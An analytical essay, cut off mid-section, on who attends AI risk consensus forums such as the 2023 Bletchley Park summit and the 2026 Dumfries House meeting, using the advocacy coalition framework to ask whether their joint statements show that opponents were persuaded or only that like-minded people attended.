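# Who attends AI risk consensus forums, and what their agreement shows

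## What is a cross-coalition forum supposed to do?

AI risk forums are meetings and standing dialogues in which scientists, company staff, officials and campaigners look for common ground on the dangers of artificial intelligence. They can last a day or run for years. Many end in a joint statement, which supporters can present to governments and the press as the view of experts. The dangers discussed range from biased hiring software to the loss of human control over very capable systems, and people who work on AI disagree sharply about which deserve attention.

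That disagreement makes a joint statement hard to interpret. Suppose 40 people attend a meeting and 38 of them sign a statement that advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe. If 20 of the signatories believed this when they arrived, the other 18 either changed their minds at the meeting or signed without being convinced. If all 38 already believed it, the meeting changed nobody's mind, and people who disagreed may not have attended. The statement would read the same in both cases, so a reader needs to know whether any opponents attended before judging whether the meeting persuaded them.

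Political scientists have met the same problem in disputes over water, energy and climate. One theory they apply to these disputes, the advocacy coalition framework, includes a claim about the kind of forum in which opponents learn from each other.

### Coalitions and what their members believe

Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created the framework in the 1980s, partly because they thought other accounts of policymaking took too little notice of scientific and technical information. Weible and Nohrstedt briefly summarize it in *The advocacy coalition framework*. Researchers still apply and revise it. Jenkins-Smith and Weible's edited book *The Advocacy Coalition Framework* (2025) contains eleven case studies from around the world.

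The framework's unit of study is the policy subsystem, which consists of a topic, a territory, and everyone who tries to influence policy on that topic there. For AI policy in one country, that would include officials, company lobbyists, academics, campaign groups and journalists. A coalition is a group of people and organisations within the subsystem that share basic beliefs about the policy problem and coordinate their actions on it. This coordination can range from swapping information to carrying out a joint plan. Weible and Nohrstedt report that studies regularly find between one and five coalitions in a subsystem.

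*Coalitions, coordination, and contestation* (Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues, 2025) defines three levels of belief. Deep core beliefs are fundamental values that a person applies to every policy area. One example that matters a good deal in arguments about AI is a person's view of how much the interests of future generations should count against those of disadvantaged people alive today. Policy core beliefs are basic beliefs about one policy area, such as the belief that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Secondary beliefs concern means and details, such as how much computing power a developer may use to train a model before it must report the work to a regulator.

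Some levels of belief change more easily than others. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected people to give up secondary beliefs before admitting a weakness in a policy core belief. They expected the line-up of allies and opponents to stay fairly stable for a decade or so, though the evidence on this is mixed and some members do defect. They also expected members of a coalition to agree substantially on policy core beliefs and rather less on secondary ones. If everyone at an AI forum belongs to one coalition, then under this theory they would probably agree that AI could cause a catastrophe before the forum even met. It would be more of an achievement for them to agree on a secondary matter such as a reporting threshold.

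Policy-oriented learning is a lasting change in beliefs or intentions about policy that comes from experience or new information. People may come to better understand their own goals, the causes of a problem, or which arguments persuade which people, so someone can learn a lot from an opponent and still disagree. Researchers who use the framework try to follow a dispute for ten years or more. By that standard, a signature from the final afternoon of a conference is weak evidence of learning, because it does not show what the signatory thought a month earlier or would think a year later.

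The framework's idea of the "devil shift", a tendency to exaggerate both the power and the malice of one's opponents, helps explain why opponents might avoid each other. It arises because people have limited capacity to process information, so they filter it through the beliefs they already hold, and because they remember losses better than gains. It also helps hold a coalition together, since inaction seems riskier when opponents seem frightening.

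*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects accusations that researchers on present harms and researchers on catastrophic risk have made against each other. Some researchers on present harms say that talk of extinction has "hijacked" the conversation about AI, and a few trace the whole catastrophic-risk agenda to eugenics. Some researchers on catastrophic risk have dismissed work on present harms as a set of politically one-sided "pet issues", or as a fight over status. The paper did not measure whether either side misjudges the other, and some of the complaints may be fair. Still, people who think this badly of each other have a reason to avoid meeting, and if they don't meet, they lose the most direct way of discovering a mistake.

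### The forum hypothesis

According to the framework, as Weible and Nohrstedt describe it, people with opposing belief systems are most likely to learn from each other when a forum has enough prestige "to force professionals from different coalitions to participate" and professional norms dominate the discussion.

Nobody can "force" a professor or a chief executive to attend a workshop. *Policy forums* (Fischer and Leifeld, 2015) assumes that people are free to stay away, and that they come when they expect the benefits to outweigh the time and effort. One possible benefit is avoiding the bad impression that an absence would make. A workable reading of the first condition is therefore that a forum is prestigious enough when people who disagree with its likely conclusions would lose standing or influence by staying away.

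The second condition is common analytical training and norms, which Weible and Nohrstedt describe as the basis of professional forums. Participants who share a training can at least agree on what would count as a good argument. This condition is hard to meet in AI. Bristow and colleagues trace work on present harms to research on algorithmic fairness, critical theory and the social study of science. They trace work on catastrophic risk to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory and to a community that formed around preventing human extinction. The two groups have often had little substantive contact. An organiser who runs a meeting by the norms of machine learning engineering may think those norms are neutral, but half of the people who ought to be there may disagree.

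The hypothesis applies only to forums that both sides attend. A forum whose participants all come from one coalition fails condition (a), however prestigious it is within that coalition. Its results, whether a warm closing statement or a fruitless meeting, are therefore not evidence about whether opponents learn from each other at prestigious professional forums. If the organisers invited the other side and it refused, the refusal suggests that the forum lacked the pull that condition (a) requires, but it does not show what would have happened if the other side had come.

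Attendance is not enough either. Wagner and Ylä-Anttila's *Can policy forums overcome echo chamber effects by enabling policy learning?* argues that organisations with different views must both take part and use the chance to learn from people outside their usual networks. A cross-coalition forum therefore needs members of opposing coalitions to take part and discuss what divides them, so a meeting where a single critic speaks briefly on an unrelated panel does not qualify.

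In a within-coalition forum, by contrast, participants share the policy core belief at issue, however much they differ in country, party or profession. For example, a meeting of American and Chinese scientists who all fear that humans could lose control of AI would be a within-coalition forum on whether such a loss of control is possible, even though it would cross a serious geopolitical divide. Such a meeting may still be worth arranging, and it may be hard to arrange.

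People do learn at such meetings. According to *Expert-Based Information and Policy Subsystems* (Weible, 2008), the framework predicts that when conflict is intense, people learn within coalitions, not between them. Weible and Nohrstedt cite a review which found that this kind of learning reinforces members' existing beliefs. Participants in a one-sided forum may therefore leave better informed and more certain than they came.

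A forum that included rival coalitions would still face other obstacles. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected the most cross-coalition learning at intermediate levels of conflict. With too little conflict, rivals attend to more pressing matters, and with too much, they defend their positions and spend their effort refuting each other. Both sides also need the technical resources to take part in the debate, and the dispute should involve secondary beliefs on at least one side. Learning is more likely where there are accepted data and theory, which makes it less likely in debates over forecasts of losing control of future AI, where people dispute even which data and theories are relevant.

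A forum could also influence policy without changing either coalition's views. The technical information it provides may change the views of policy brokers, people whose main concern is to keep a conflict within tolerable limits and reach a reasonable settlement, and they may then change policy. Tests of the forum hypothesis have given mixed results.

### Open and closed forums

A forum is open if anyone with an interest can join, as at an AI conference with public registration, and closed if it restricts who may take part, as at an invitation-only retreat. A closed forum lets its organisers decide who may participate, and Fischer and Leifeld count this power among the reasons for founding a forum.

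Whether a forum is open or invitation-only does not determine its mix of views, though. An organiser can invite equal numbers of people who believe in catastrophic risk and people who doubt it, while an open meeting can end up one-sided because the doubters did not think it worth attending.

A forum's attendance rules also don't determine whether its discussions are public. An invitation-only meeting can publish a full transcript, for example. Fischer and Leifeld treat transparency as a separate feature of a forum, with arguments for and against it. In private, participants can change position or admit that a problem is complicated without losing face, and they feel less pressure from the people they represent. In public, speakers tend to treat opponents with more respect, and outsiders can see who decided what and why.

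Scholars also disagree about what counts as a forum. Fischer and Leifeld reserve "policy forum" for bodies that meet repeatedly, have a clear membership, include diverse members (even from opposing camps) and do not campaign for a particular interest. Their definition excludes one-off conferences and recurring conferences of partisans, so an annual gathering of people who all want stricter AI rules would not qualify. Wagner and Ylä-Anttila count any meeting at which interested organisations exchange ideas about policy, however often it takes place and whichever interests attend. Their broader definition suits AI better because it includes single summits and workshops, but it also allows a meeting to be called a forum even if everyone there already agreed.

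### Four camps, and people who fit none of them

Disagreement over AI risk became widely visible in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. More than 30,000 people signed. Other researchers who work on the dangers of AI objected strongly that the letter focused on speculative risks and passed over harms the industry was already causing.

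"Camp" is a safer term than "coalition" for the groups in this argument, because evidence that they coordinate is uneven. A camp is a set of people with similar views of AI risk, whether or not they coordinate. Critics describe the catastrophic-risk camp as better organised than the others, and some of its members dispute that it has more resources. Four camps come up most often in discussions of who attends forums.

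People worried about catastrophic risk think that if AI keeps advancing, someone will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that humans cannot control. They also think that nobody has a reliable way to make such agents' goals compatible with human goals, and that powerful people could use advanced systems against everyone else. Many of them also care about present harms. They think a danger to everyone alive and to later generations needs work before it arrives.

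AI ethics scholars study the harm AI systems do to people now, such as when an automated system turns down a job applicant or a borrower because of a biased pattern in its data. They trace these harms to unequal power and old prejudice in society, which technology amplifies. They believe that developers have real choices and should be held accountable for them, and that the people most affected should get attention first. Most of them consider the probability of uncontrollable AI negligible for the foreseeable future. Bristow and colleagues point out that "near-term", a common label for these scholars' concerns, is a poor one because discrimination and inequality are not going to end soon.

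Accelerationists, some of whom use the label "e/acc" (effective accelerationism), want AI to develop faster. They believe that the technology will bring cures, growth and abundance, that each year of delay also harms people, and that heavy regulation mostly protects companies that are already large. The investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay on the subject is titled *Why AI Will Save the World*. The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed one variant, "d/acc", which would speed up defensive technologies in particular.

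Industry sceptics are people in or close to technology companies who doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk. (The phrase could also mean people who distrust the industry, but many of those are ethics scholars.) They see AI systems as products whose faults engineers can find and fix, and they prefer rules for particular uses to rules based on scenarios they consider unproven. They do not necessarily want AI to develop faster, and may be content with ordinary product regulation.

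Bristow and colleagues object to sorting people into camps like this. They call the supposed split between "Ethics" and "Alignment" (their shorthand for the catastrophic-risk side) a false binary. The two groups overlap and argue among themselves. People also disagree about whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether openly released models are dangerous, and whether the concentration of power in AI companies is undemocratic, and their answers do not divide neatly into two sides. Security professionals, open-source developers, regulators and people in the majority world (the poorer countries, where most people live) bring further perspectives, and all of these groups include people on the political left and right. Sorting people into four camps instead of two has the same problem.

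Sorting opinions into exclusive groups can also do harm. Political scientists regard it as a risk factor for destructive conflict, and it leaves fewer "surprising validators", Bristow and colleagues' term for people who will say in public that the other side has a point.

Defenders of the advocacy coalition framework can reply that they knowingly simplify when they group people into coalitions, because a subsystem has too many participants to describe one by one. That is a fair defence of the method, but it does not justify inferring a person's beliefs from their job title. The simplification may also become outdated quickly. Wesche and colleagues cite research on the shift to sustainable technologies in which simple for-or-against disputes gave way to disagreements about the level of ambition and the choice of policy instruments.

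This objection affects how we should judge forums. Bristow and colleagues find that both of their groups want robust regulation, think that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and support many of the same policy proposals. So if an ethics scholar and a catastrophic-risk researcher agree after a meeting that AI needs regulating, they probably agreed beforehand. Whether a participant adds disagreement also depends on the forum's topic. An engineer who thinks loss of control is plausible, distrusts the large laboratories and opposes any limit on openly released models would bring real disagreement to a forum on open release, but not to one on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, because she already thinks it could.

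## How one-sided have forums on AI risk been?

Critics say that organisers of AI risk forums mostly bring together people who already fear a catastrophe, and that AI ethics scholars, accelerationists and industry sceptics are missing. The available attendance lists only partly support this. AI ethics groups attended the best-known forum, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who opposes a coordinated slowdown of AI, spoke at King Charles's meeting at Dumfries House in 2026. But the organisers' announcements for both events give too little detail about individual guests for an outsider to judge the balance of views.

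### A rule for sorting participants

Testing whether a forum was one-sided requires a rule for deciding which participants were already convinced. A simple approach is to write the belief at issue as a sentence that a person could accept or reject, such as "advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe". A researcher then checks what each participant had said about it in papers, interviews, testimony or signed letters before being invited, and records whether they accepted the belief, rejected it, held a mixed view, or had no known position.

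Without a cut-off at the invitation date, someone who arrived doubtful about AI risk and then changed her mind would seem to have been convinced all along. If the invitation date is private, the date the organisers announced the forum is a reasonable substitute.

Coders should separately report how many attendees' views are unknown, rather than guess what they believe. If 40 people attend, of whom 4 had publicly rejected the belief and 16 had said nothing about it, the share of doubters is between 10% and 50%. That range is wide, but it accurately reflects what an outsider knows.

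The wording of the belief also matters a lot. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and 111 replied. Field reports that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures total 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. A researcher coding their views would count them as believers under one wording and as doubters under the other. They could also sign a statement that AI researchers should take catastrophe seriously without changing their minds.

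### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government held the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its topic was "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), officials described a small gathering of governments, firms, researchers and campaign groups "who have already done thinking in this area". Matt Clifford, a leading figure in the planning, explained that the venue was small and the summit tightly focused. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023), he expected about 100 people, split roughly between ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society. About 150 government and industry leaders came in the end, by the count in Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who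 Will Get to Make Them?*

The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, defended the summit's focus on catastrophe in a speech the week before it. He said people need not lose sleep over existential risk yet, but the consequences would be very serious if it happened, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. He wanted the summit to agree the first international statement on the nature of these risks.

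The UK government's list of expected attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names 46 academic and civil society bodies, 27 governments besides the host, 40 companies and related bodies, and 7 multilateral organisations, for a total of 120. It names no individuals, so the coding rule can be applied only roughly, using organisations in place of people.

Seven of the 46 academic and civil society bodies already did or funded work on extreme risks from AI: the Alignment Research Center, the Centre for AI Safety, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Concordia AI, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. Five were known for work on present harms: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Centre for Democracy and Technology, and the Mozilla Foundation. Most of the other 34 are universities, academies and broad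 think tanks, which have no single view of AI risk and so count as unknown. Another coder might classify two or three of these bodies differently.

By this count, the catastrophic-risk camp supplied between 15% and 89% of the academic and civil society bodies, a range too wide to be of much use. The count does rule out the claim that the government excluded prominent critics of AI's present harms, since it invited them and they attended.

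An organisation's name on the list can also mislead readers about which views were represented. Hugging Face, which hosts openly released AI models, was listed, and its chief ethics scientist, Margaret Mitchell, is well known for speaking about AI's present harms. But Scientific American noted that Mitchell was in the United States that week, at Senator Chuck Schumer's forum. Someone else represented the company at Bletchley. Meta was also listed, and its chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, thought the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe was effectively zero, but the list does not say whom Meta sent. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, by contrast, had all signed a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

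#### The letter from outside

Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to Sunak calling the summit "a missed opportunity". Three groups coordinated the letter: Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; the Trades Union Congress (TUC); and the Open Rights Group, a digital rights group. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* lists Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and the American union federation AFL-CIO among the signatories.

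The signatories called the summit a closed-door event that focused too much on speculation about remote existential risks from systems built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules. They gave much more immediate examples of AI risk: an algorithm firing a worker, a lender profiling an applicant by postcode, and police relying on discredited software to predict crime. They asked for the people most exposed to such harms to have an equal say.

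The summit left out many of the letter's signatories, but Mozilla and the AI Now Institute both signed it and appear on the government's list of attendees. The clearest gap was in the representation of workers. Union confederations representing tens of millions of people signed the letter, but the government's list includes no trade unions. A count by camp alone would not show this gap because it doesn't match any of the four camps.

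The complaint that big technology companies dominated is harder to assess. Of the 120 organisations, 40 were companies or related bodies, fewer than the academic and civil society bodies. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that 34 of the 40 were technology companies and half of the 40 had American headquarters. The critics had better evidence about the agenda. Scientific American pointed out that the official term "frontier AI" echoed the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own self-policing body.

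On 31 October, the day before the summit, the letter's three coordinators spoke at an alternative event in London, the AI and Society Forum. In a session on what a different summit would look like, the hosts asked everyone to sum up their lesson for Bletchley in about five words. Connected by Data's *What would an alternative AI Summit look like?* (2023) lists 15 answers, including "I don't feel represented there", "Resist AI" and "AI discussions dangerously polarised". None mentions a fear of losing control of AI. The alternative forum may have been as one-sided as the summit its speakers criticised, though these answers are thin evidence.

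#### The statement from inside

Some of the summit's guests also protested. After 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing to keep deliberating on how to deploy AI safely, a group of civil society participants released a statement. Scientific American described the signatories as 11 organisations, but the text in the AI Now Institute's *As leaders look to international dialogues, civil society summit attendees urge prioritizing regulation* lists seven organisations and five individuals.

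They wanted governments to enforce existing laws first and then add binding rules, including independent testing at every stage of development. They wrote that companies should not assess their own systems. They also pointed out that the government had invited only a small subset of the civil society groups working on AI, so their statement could not represent the many communities that AI affects.

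One of the seven organisations, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, works on extreme risks but signed a statement demanding action on present harms, which makes it an example of what Bristow and colleagues call a surprising validator. Without its cut-off date, the coding rule could class RealML and Responsible AI UK by their signatures on the same statement, even though they signed after the government had invited them.

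The attendees complained more about what people discussed at Bletchley than about who was there. Chinasa T. Okolo of the Brookings Institution, one of the five individual signatories, told Scientific American that the main conversations dealt with the risks of frontier models and left out harms to data labellers, who prepare the examples from which AI systems learn. Opposing sides seem to have taken part, as a cross-coalition forum requires, but according to the critics they discussed little of what divides them.

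A government minister, by contrast, told the UK Parliament that "an unprecedented range of attendees" had agreed measures over the two days. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* likewise found a wide range of expert views from across the globe, and praised Sunak's decision to invite China. The school was on the list of attendees. These claims can be true without answering the critics, because a summit can include many countries and sectors and still reflect only one group's idea of the problem.

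### Dumfries House, September 2026

King Charles convened a much smaller meeting on 17 September 2026 at Dumfries House, the Scottish headquarters of his charity. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, facilitated it. About 30 executives, policymakers and researchers took part, according to Bloomberg, as cited in *We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026).

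News reports name only a few of the guests. ABC News' *The king and AI* (2026) lists Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive; Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chair; Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer; and Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Anthropic also sent a representative. Before the meeting, Politico reported that the guests would include Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI. Stan (2026), in *King Charles's AI guest list, and what it is not for*, pointed out that this report relied on one anonymous source, and Benanti declined to comment.

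The coding rule can classify few of these guests. Hassabis signed the extinction statement of May 2023, so he believes AI could cause a catastrophe. Huang is harder to classify. He told the meeting that when a product is not safe enough, a company should hold it back and keep engineering. That is how an industry sceptic sees AI, but it does not show whether he thinks a catastrophe is possible. More than 20 guests remain unknown.

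The named guests did disagree on one important question, whether the industry should slow down. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay arguing that it should do so deliberately. According to *King Charles III holds court with AI’s biggest players* (Gioino, 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk publicly agreed with him. Huang did not, and repeated at Dumfries House that safety is up to each company. The meeting therefore included companies on both sides of a debate about how to respond to the danger, but it is much less clear that anyone present doubted the danger itself.

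None of the guests ABC News named is an AI ethics scholar, a trade unionist or a campaigner on present harms, though Benanti, if he attended, would come closest. None is a declared accelerationist either, though Huang, like accelerationists, opposes a slowdown. The ethics camp was probably absent, but ABC News named too few of the 30 guests for us to be sure.

Ditchley then held further confidential discussions with a wider group through the autumn and published ten principles on 4 December. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the contributors, along with people from government, academia, civil society and philanthropy. It does not state how many came from each group or who proposed or opposed which passage.

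Most camps could find something to like in the 10 principles from King Charles's AI summit. The principles describe AI as an essential engine of human progress and caution at the frontier as common sense, and they call for AI's benefits and burdens to be shared fairly and for power over it to be accountable (Constantin, 2026, *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*). They also say that developers must address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks" (ABC News, 2026, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*).

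Nvidia's part in a text that mentions existential risk is weak evidence that a sceptic has changed position, because rivals can agree on broad values more easily than on regulation. Ditchley says the principles are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, so Huang and Amodei could both welcome a line about prudence and still disagree about a slowdown. Hassabis, in The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), praised the initiative because it looked beyond regulation to questions about values.

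### Different countries and parties, the same belief

Organisers often point to the variety of their guests, which is usually real but may have nothing to do with the belief at issue. Ahead of the Bletchley summit, Ditchley and the University of California, Berkeley held a discussion between Chinese participants and leading AI researchers. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, began at Ditchley's country house in October 2023. At least three of its conveners, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, had signed the extinction statement five months earlier, so they had already agreed in public that AI could cause a catastrophe. They came from rival powers and could still disagree about plenty of other things, including how far each side could trust the other to keep an agreement.

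The three conveners are only some of the participants, and coding every participant's views could reveal doubters. If it revealed none, the dialogues would be a within-coalition forum on that question, despite the geopolitical divide.

Participants can also vary in party and profession. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, and its website lists 42 organisations as signatories. They include Progressive Democrats of America, the conservative Institute for Family Studies, teachers' and actors' unions, the Congress of Christian Leaders, a parents' group, and the campaign group PauseAI. There are probably few other causes that all of them support.

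A list of signatories leaves out everyone who read the text and refused to sign, so it will show complete agreement on the declaration's central demand whatever the wider public thinks. None of the 42 signatories is a major AI developer, and the list doesn't record whether the organisers approached any.

The declaration does have signatories from both sides of a 2023 divide. That year, the AFL-CIO signed the letter that accused the Bletchley summit of speculating about remote existential risks, and the Future of Life Institute published the letter calling for a pause. In 2026, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and the Future of Life Institute both signed the declaration. Perhaps unions have come to take catastrophic risk more seriously, or the two camps may simply support the same demand for different reasons. A union can want humans in charge because it fears that software will manage and dismiss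 its members, whether or not it expects a catastrophe.

### Forums that leaned another way

Some forums on AI's dangers have not leaned towards catastrophic risk. St George's House, a discussion centre at Windsor Castle, held a consultation on the threats and opportunities of AI two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Its working groups covered misinformation, social disruption, dangerous activities, and lawmaking. The organisers left out the favourite subject of each side in the debate over AI risk. According to St George's House's *AI* (2024), they "consciously omitted" both existential risk and bias from the framework for discussion, though they acknowledged that bias was relevant to the topics.

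A participant list that St George's House (2023) published that month includes people from the Ministry of Defence, Downing Street, investment firms and local government. It also includes Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who signed the open letter against the Bletchley summit. The forum was for people with a practical interest in AI, and they can't have been required to belong to the catastrophic-risk camp.

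Expert reports can also involve people with differing views. Governments at Bletchley backed a review of the science, chaired by Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025. Its senior advisers included Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, who fear a catastrophe. They also included Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI, and Alondra Nelson, who had signed the civil society statement at Bletchley. Advisers comment on drafts and need not endorse every finding, so the list shows that critics had access to the process but not that they were persuaded.

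Safety advocates were most likely to be on the margins at the later government summits. At the third, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Amodei called that summit a missed opportunity, as unions and human rights groups had called Bletchley for the opposite reason. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* describes dozens of governments and companies outlining commitments to make AI open, sustainable and useful to the public, and attendees who saw these goals competing with others. This suggests that the agenda had moved away from catastrophic risk, though it does not establish that fewer safety advocates attended.

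India's 2026 summit was the first in the series that people could attend without an invitation. But Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* reports one panellist's complaint that the main discussions excluded civil society organisations on the day when the heads of the big technology companies attended. She was speaking on the summit's only all-women panel, which organisers had put in a far-off room in the last session of the last day. On this evidence, civil society was again the marginal group. Safety advocates may have fared no better, but the complaint doesn't cover them.

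The annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is the best candidate for a forum that mixes the AI safety and AI ethics camps by design. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting them mainly through the 2026 conference. They chose IASEAI because it attracts a substantial group of technical safety researchers as well as the scholars who attend AI ethics conferences.

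The sample was well balanced by discipline, with 32 technical researchers, 26 who study AI in its social setting, 25 in governance and 10 in philosophy and related fields. Of the 93 respondents, 77 identified with more than one area. Nine in ten lived in North America or Europe. The technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than the others.

Interviewees liked having a shared venue, but felt that the community around it still leaned towards AI safety. A governance researcher said that "the safety groups have money and presence", and a researcher on the social side said that attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year". These are only two people in a group of 17, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that interview volunteers were probably already interested in the survey's topic, research with human subjects. Still, both speakers had reason to know the field, and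 their remarks suggest that a forum can include a mix of people without putting them on an equal footing.

Survey respondents also rated four dangers, including human extinction. As a group, they rated extinction among the higher risks, and the technical, social and governance researchers barely differed on how serious each danger was. A conference that draws on people like these could include many disciplines and still have little disagreement about whether extinction deserves attention. Such agreement may arise because the concern is widespread among researchers on AI's harms, or because those who don't share it go elsewhere.

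### How forums compare with the wider field

Whether a forum's attendees are one-sided can be judged only by comparison, usually with a survey of AI researchers. Field's survey is useful because he asked directly about scepticism. He found that 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated, and 42% agreed that AI able to outdo the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about. Views varied by occupation. On whether the risks are overstated, where 1 means strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement, academics averaged 3.27, people in industry 3.57 and safety researchers 1.57.

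A random sample of 30 people from a field like this would include about 13 who think catastrophic risks are overstated. The chance of it including none would be about one in 20 million. Forums don't choose their guests at random, but if a coder found a meeting of 30 machine learning researchers without one such sceptic, luck would not be a plausible explanation. The absence would have to result from the organisers' choices or the guests' own.

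An older and much larger survey had similar results. The research group AI Impacts surveyed thousands of researchers who had published at a leading machine learning conference, and according to Field, roughly 40% of them put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. That is a striking level of worry for a profession to have about its own work, though most respondents put the chance at 10% or less.

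Surveys have selection problems of their own. Nine in ten of the people Field emailed did not respond, so the true share who think the risks are overstated could be anywhere from about 4%, if no non-respondents think so, to about 94%, if all of them do. Both extremes are implausible, but where the figure falls between them cannot be determined from the survey alone. People who care about AI safety may be more willing to answer a questionnaire about it. Field also recruited most of his safety researchers from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, so their very low average may partly reflect that programme.

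The survey by Bo and colleagues is even less suited to measuring scepticism, because it accepted only people who said they worked on AI safety or ethics. That rule would have excluded an engineer who thinks the whole subject is overblown. Field mostly surveyed machine learning authors, who are the wrong comparison group for a summit that sets out to represent the public. A survey of that profession would not have shown, for example, that no trade unions were at Bletchley.

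## How do invitations narrow a forum?

Organisers decide whom to invite and on what terms before anyone has the chance to refuse. Those choices can leave out a camp even if nobody meant to exclude it.

An attendance list can't show whether invitations narrowed a forum, because it leaves out the people who declined. At a European congress on evolutionary biology in 2011, women gave only 15% of the invited symposium talks, although they were 46% of all presenters. Schroeder, Dugdale and colleagues (2013), in *Fewer invited talks by women in evolutionary biology symposia*, asked the organisers about their original invitations. Women had received 23% of them, and half of the women invited had declined, compared with 26% of the men.

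Career stage can also distort an invitation list. Ford, Brick and colleagues (2018), in *Gender inequity in speaking opportunities at the American Geophysical Union Fall Meeting*, found that 12% of men's contributions to this very large geoscience conference were invited, compared with 10% of women's. Among early-career and mid-career scientists, though, the women's rate was slightly higher. The overall gap arose partly because a larger share of the women were students, whom session organisers seldom invite.

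These studies are about gender, not beliefs about AI, but the same caution applies. A lopsided list is a good reason to ask for the invitation records, and what to look for depends on how the forum narrowed.

### A cap on places

Some forums are very small. In October 2025, AI Safety Connect's *AI Safety Frontier Lab Coordination Workshop* (2025) offered at most 10 places at a two-hour, invitation-only meeting in New York on how AI laboratories could coordinate on safety. One good reason to keep a meeting small is that everyone can talk to everyone else, which a large group makes impractical: ten people form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Fischer and Leifeld add that narrow groups can take positions and act in ways that broad groups cannot.

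A cap on attendance can exclude a small camp by chance. If a camp makes up a tenth of a field, a random group of 10 will include none of them about 35% of the time, and a random group of 30 about 4% of the time. Chance is much less likely to explain the absence of a group as large as the sceptics in Field's survey.

I expect that a cap more often narrows a forum by making organisers rank people, because those who seem optional lose their places first. The evidence would be a longlist showing each person's camp and where the organisers drew the line. If the longlist was mixed and the final list was not, the ranking narrowed the forum. If the longlist was already one-sided, a higher cap would probably have let in more people from the same camp.

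A tighter cap on invitations does not always hurt the under-represented group. In 2016, the American Geophysical Union cut the number of people a session's lead organiser could invite from four to two. The invitation rate then fell from 11.1% to 7.2% for women and from 14.2% to 8.7% for men. Ford and colleagues report this as a reduction in bias, but because both rates fell, the ratio between them is more informative. Women's rate went from 78% of men's to 83%, a small improvement that may have had other causes.

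### Referral through the organiser's contacts

Organisers invite people they know because nobody knows everyone in a field. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a workshop of 14 experts whom the organisers found through individual outreach and professional networks. They aimed for a balance of sectors and expertise, which is useful but different from a balance of views. Referral is also common in AI research more broadly. For *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), an interview study, researchers found some of their participants through a development bank and a United Nations office that had worked with them before.

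Referral narrows a forum if people recommend others like themselves, a tendency known as homophily. Conference invitations show some evidence of homophily. Ford and colleagues found that women received 24% of the invitations when a man led the session and 34% when a woman did. *Gender equity at scientific events* reports a similar pattern across 161 conferences, though the result was only just statistically significant. Schroeder and colleagues found no such pattern, but they studied only 30 symposia. Women may also organise more sessions in subfields where more women work, which would produce the pattern without any favouritism. A shared view of AI risk could also matter more or less to an organiser than a shared gender.

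#### How separate are safety and ethics researchers?

Two studies are relevant to whether an organiser in AI safety would know many people in AI ethics. Both define "safety" broadly enough to include reliability engineers who may have no view about catastrophe, so the safety field they describe is not the same as the catastrophic-risk camp.

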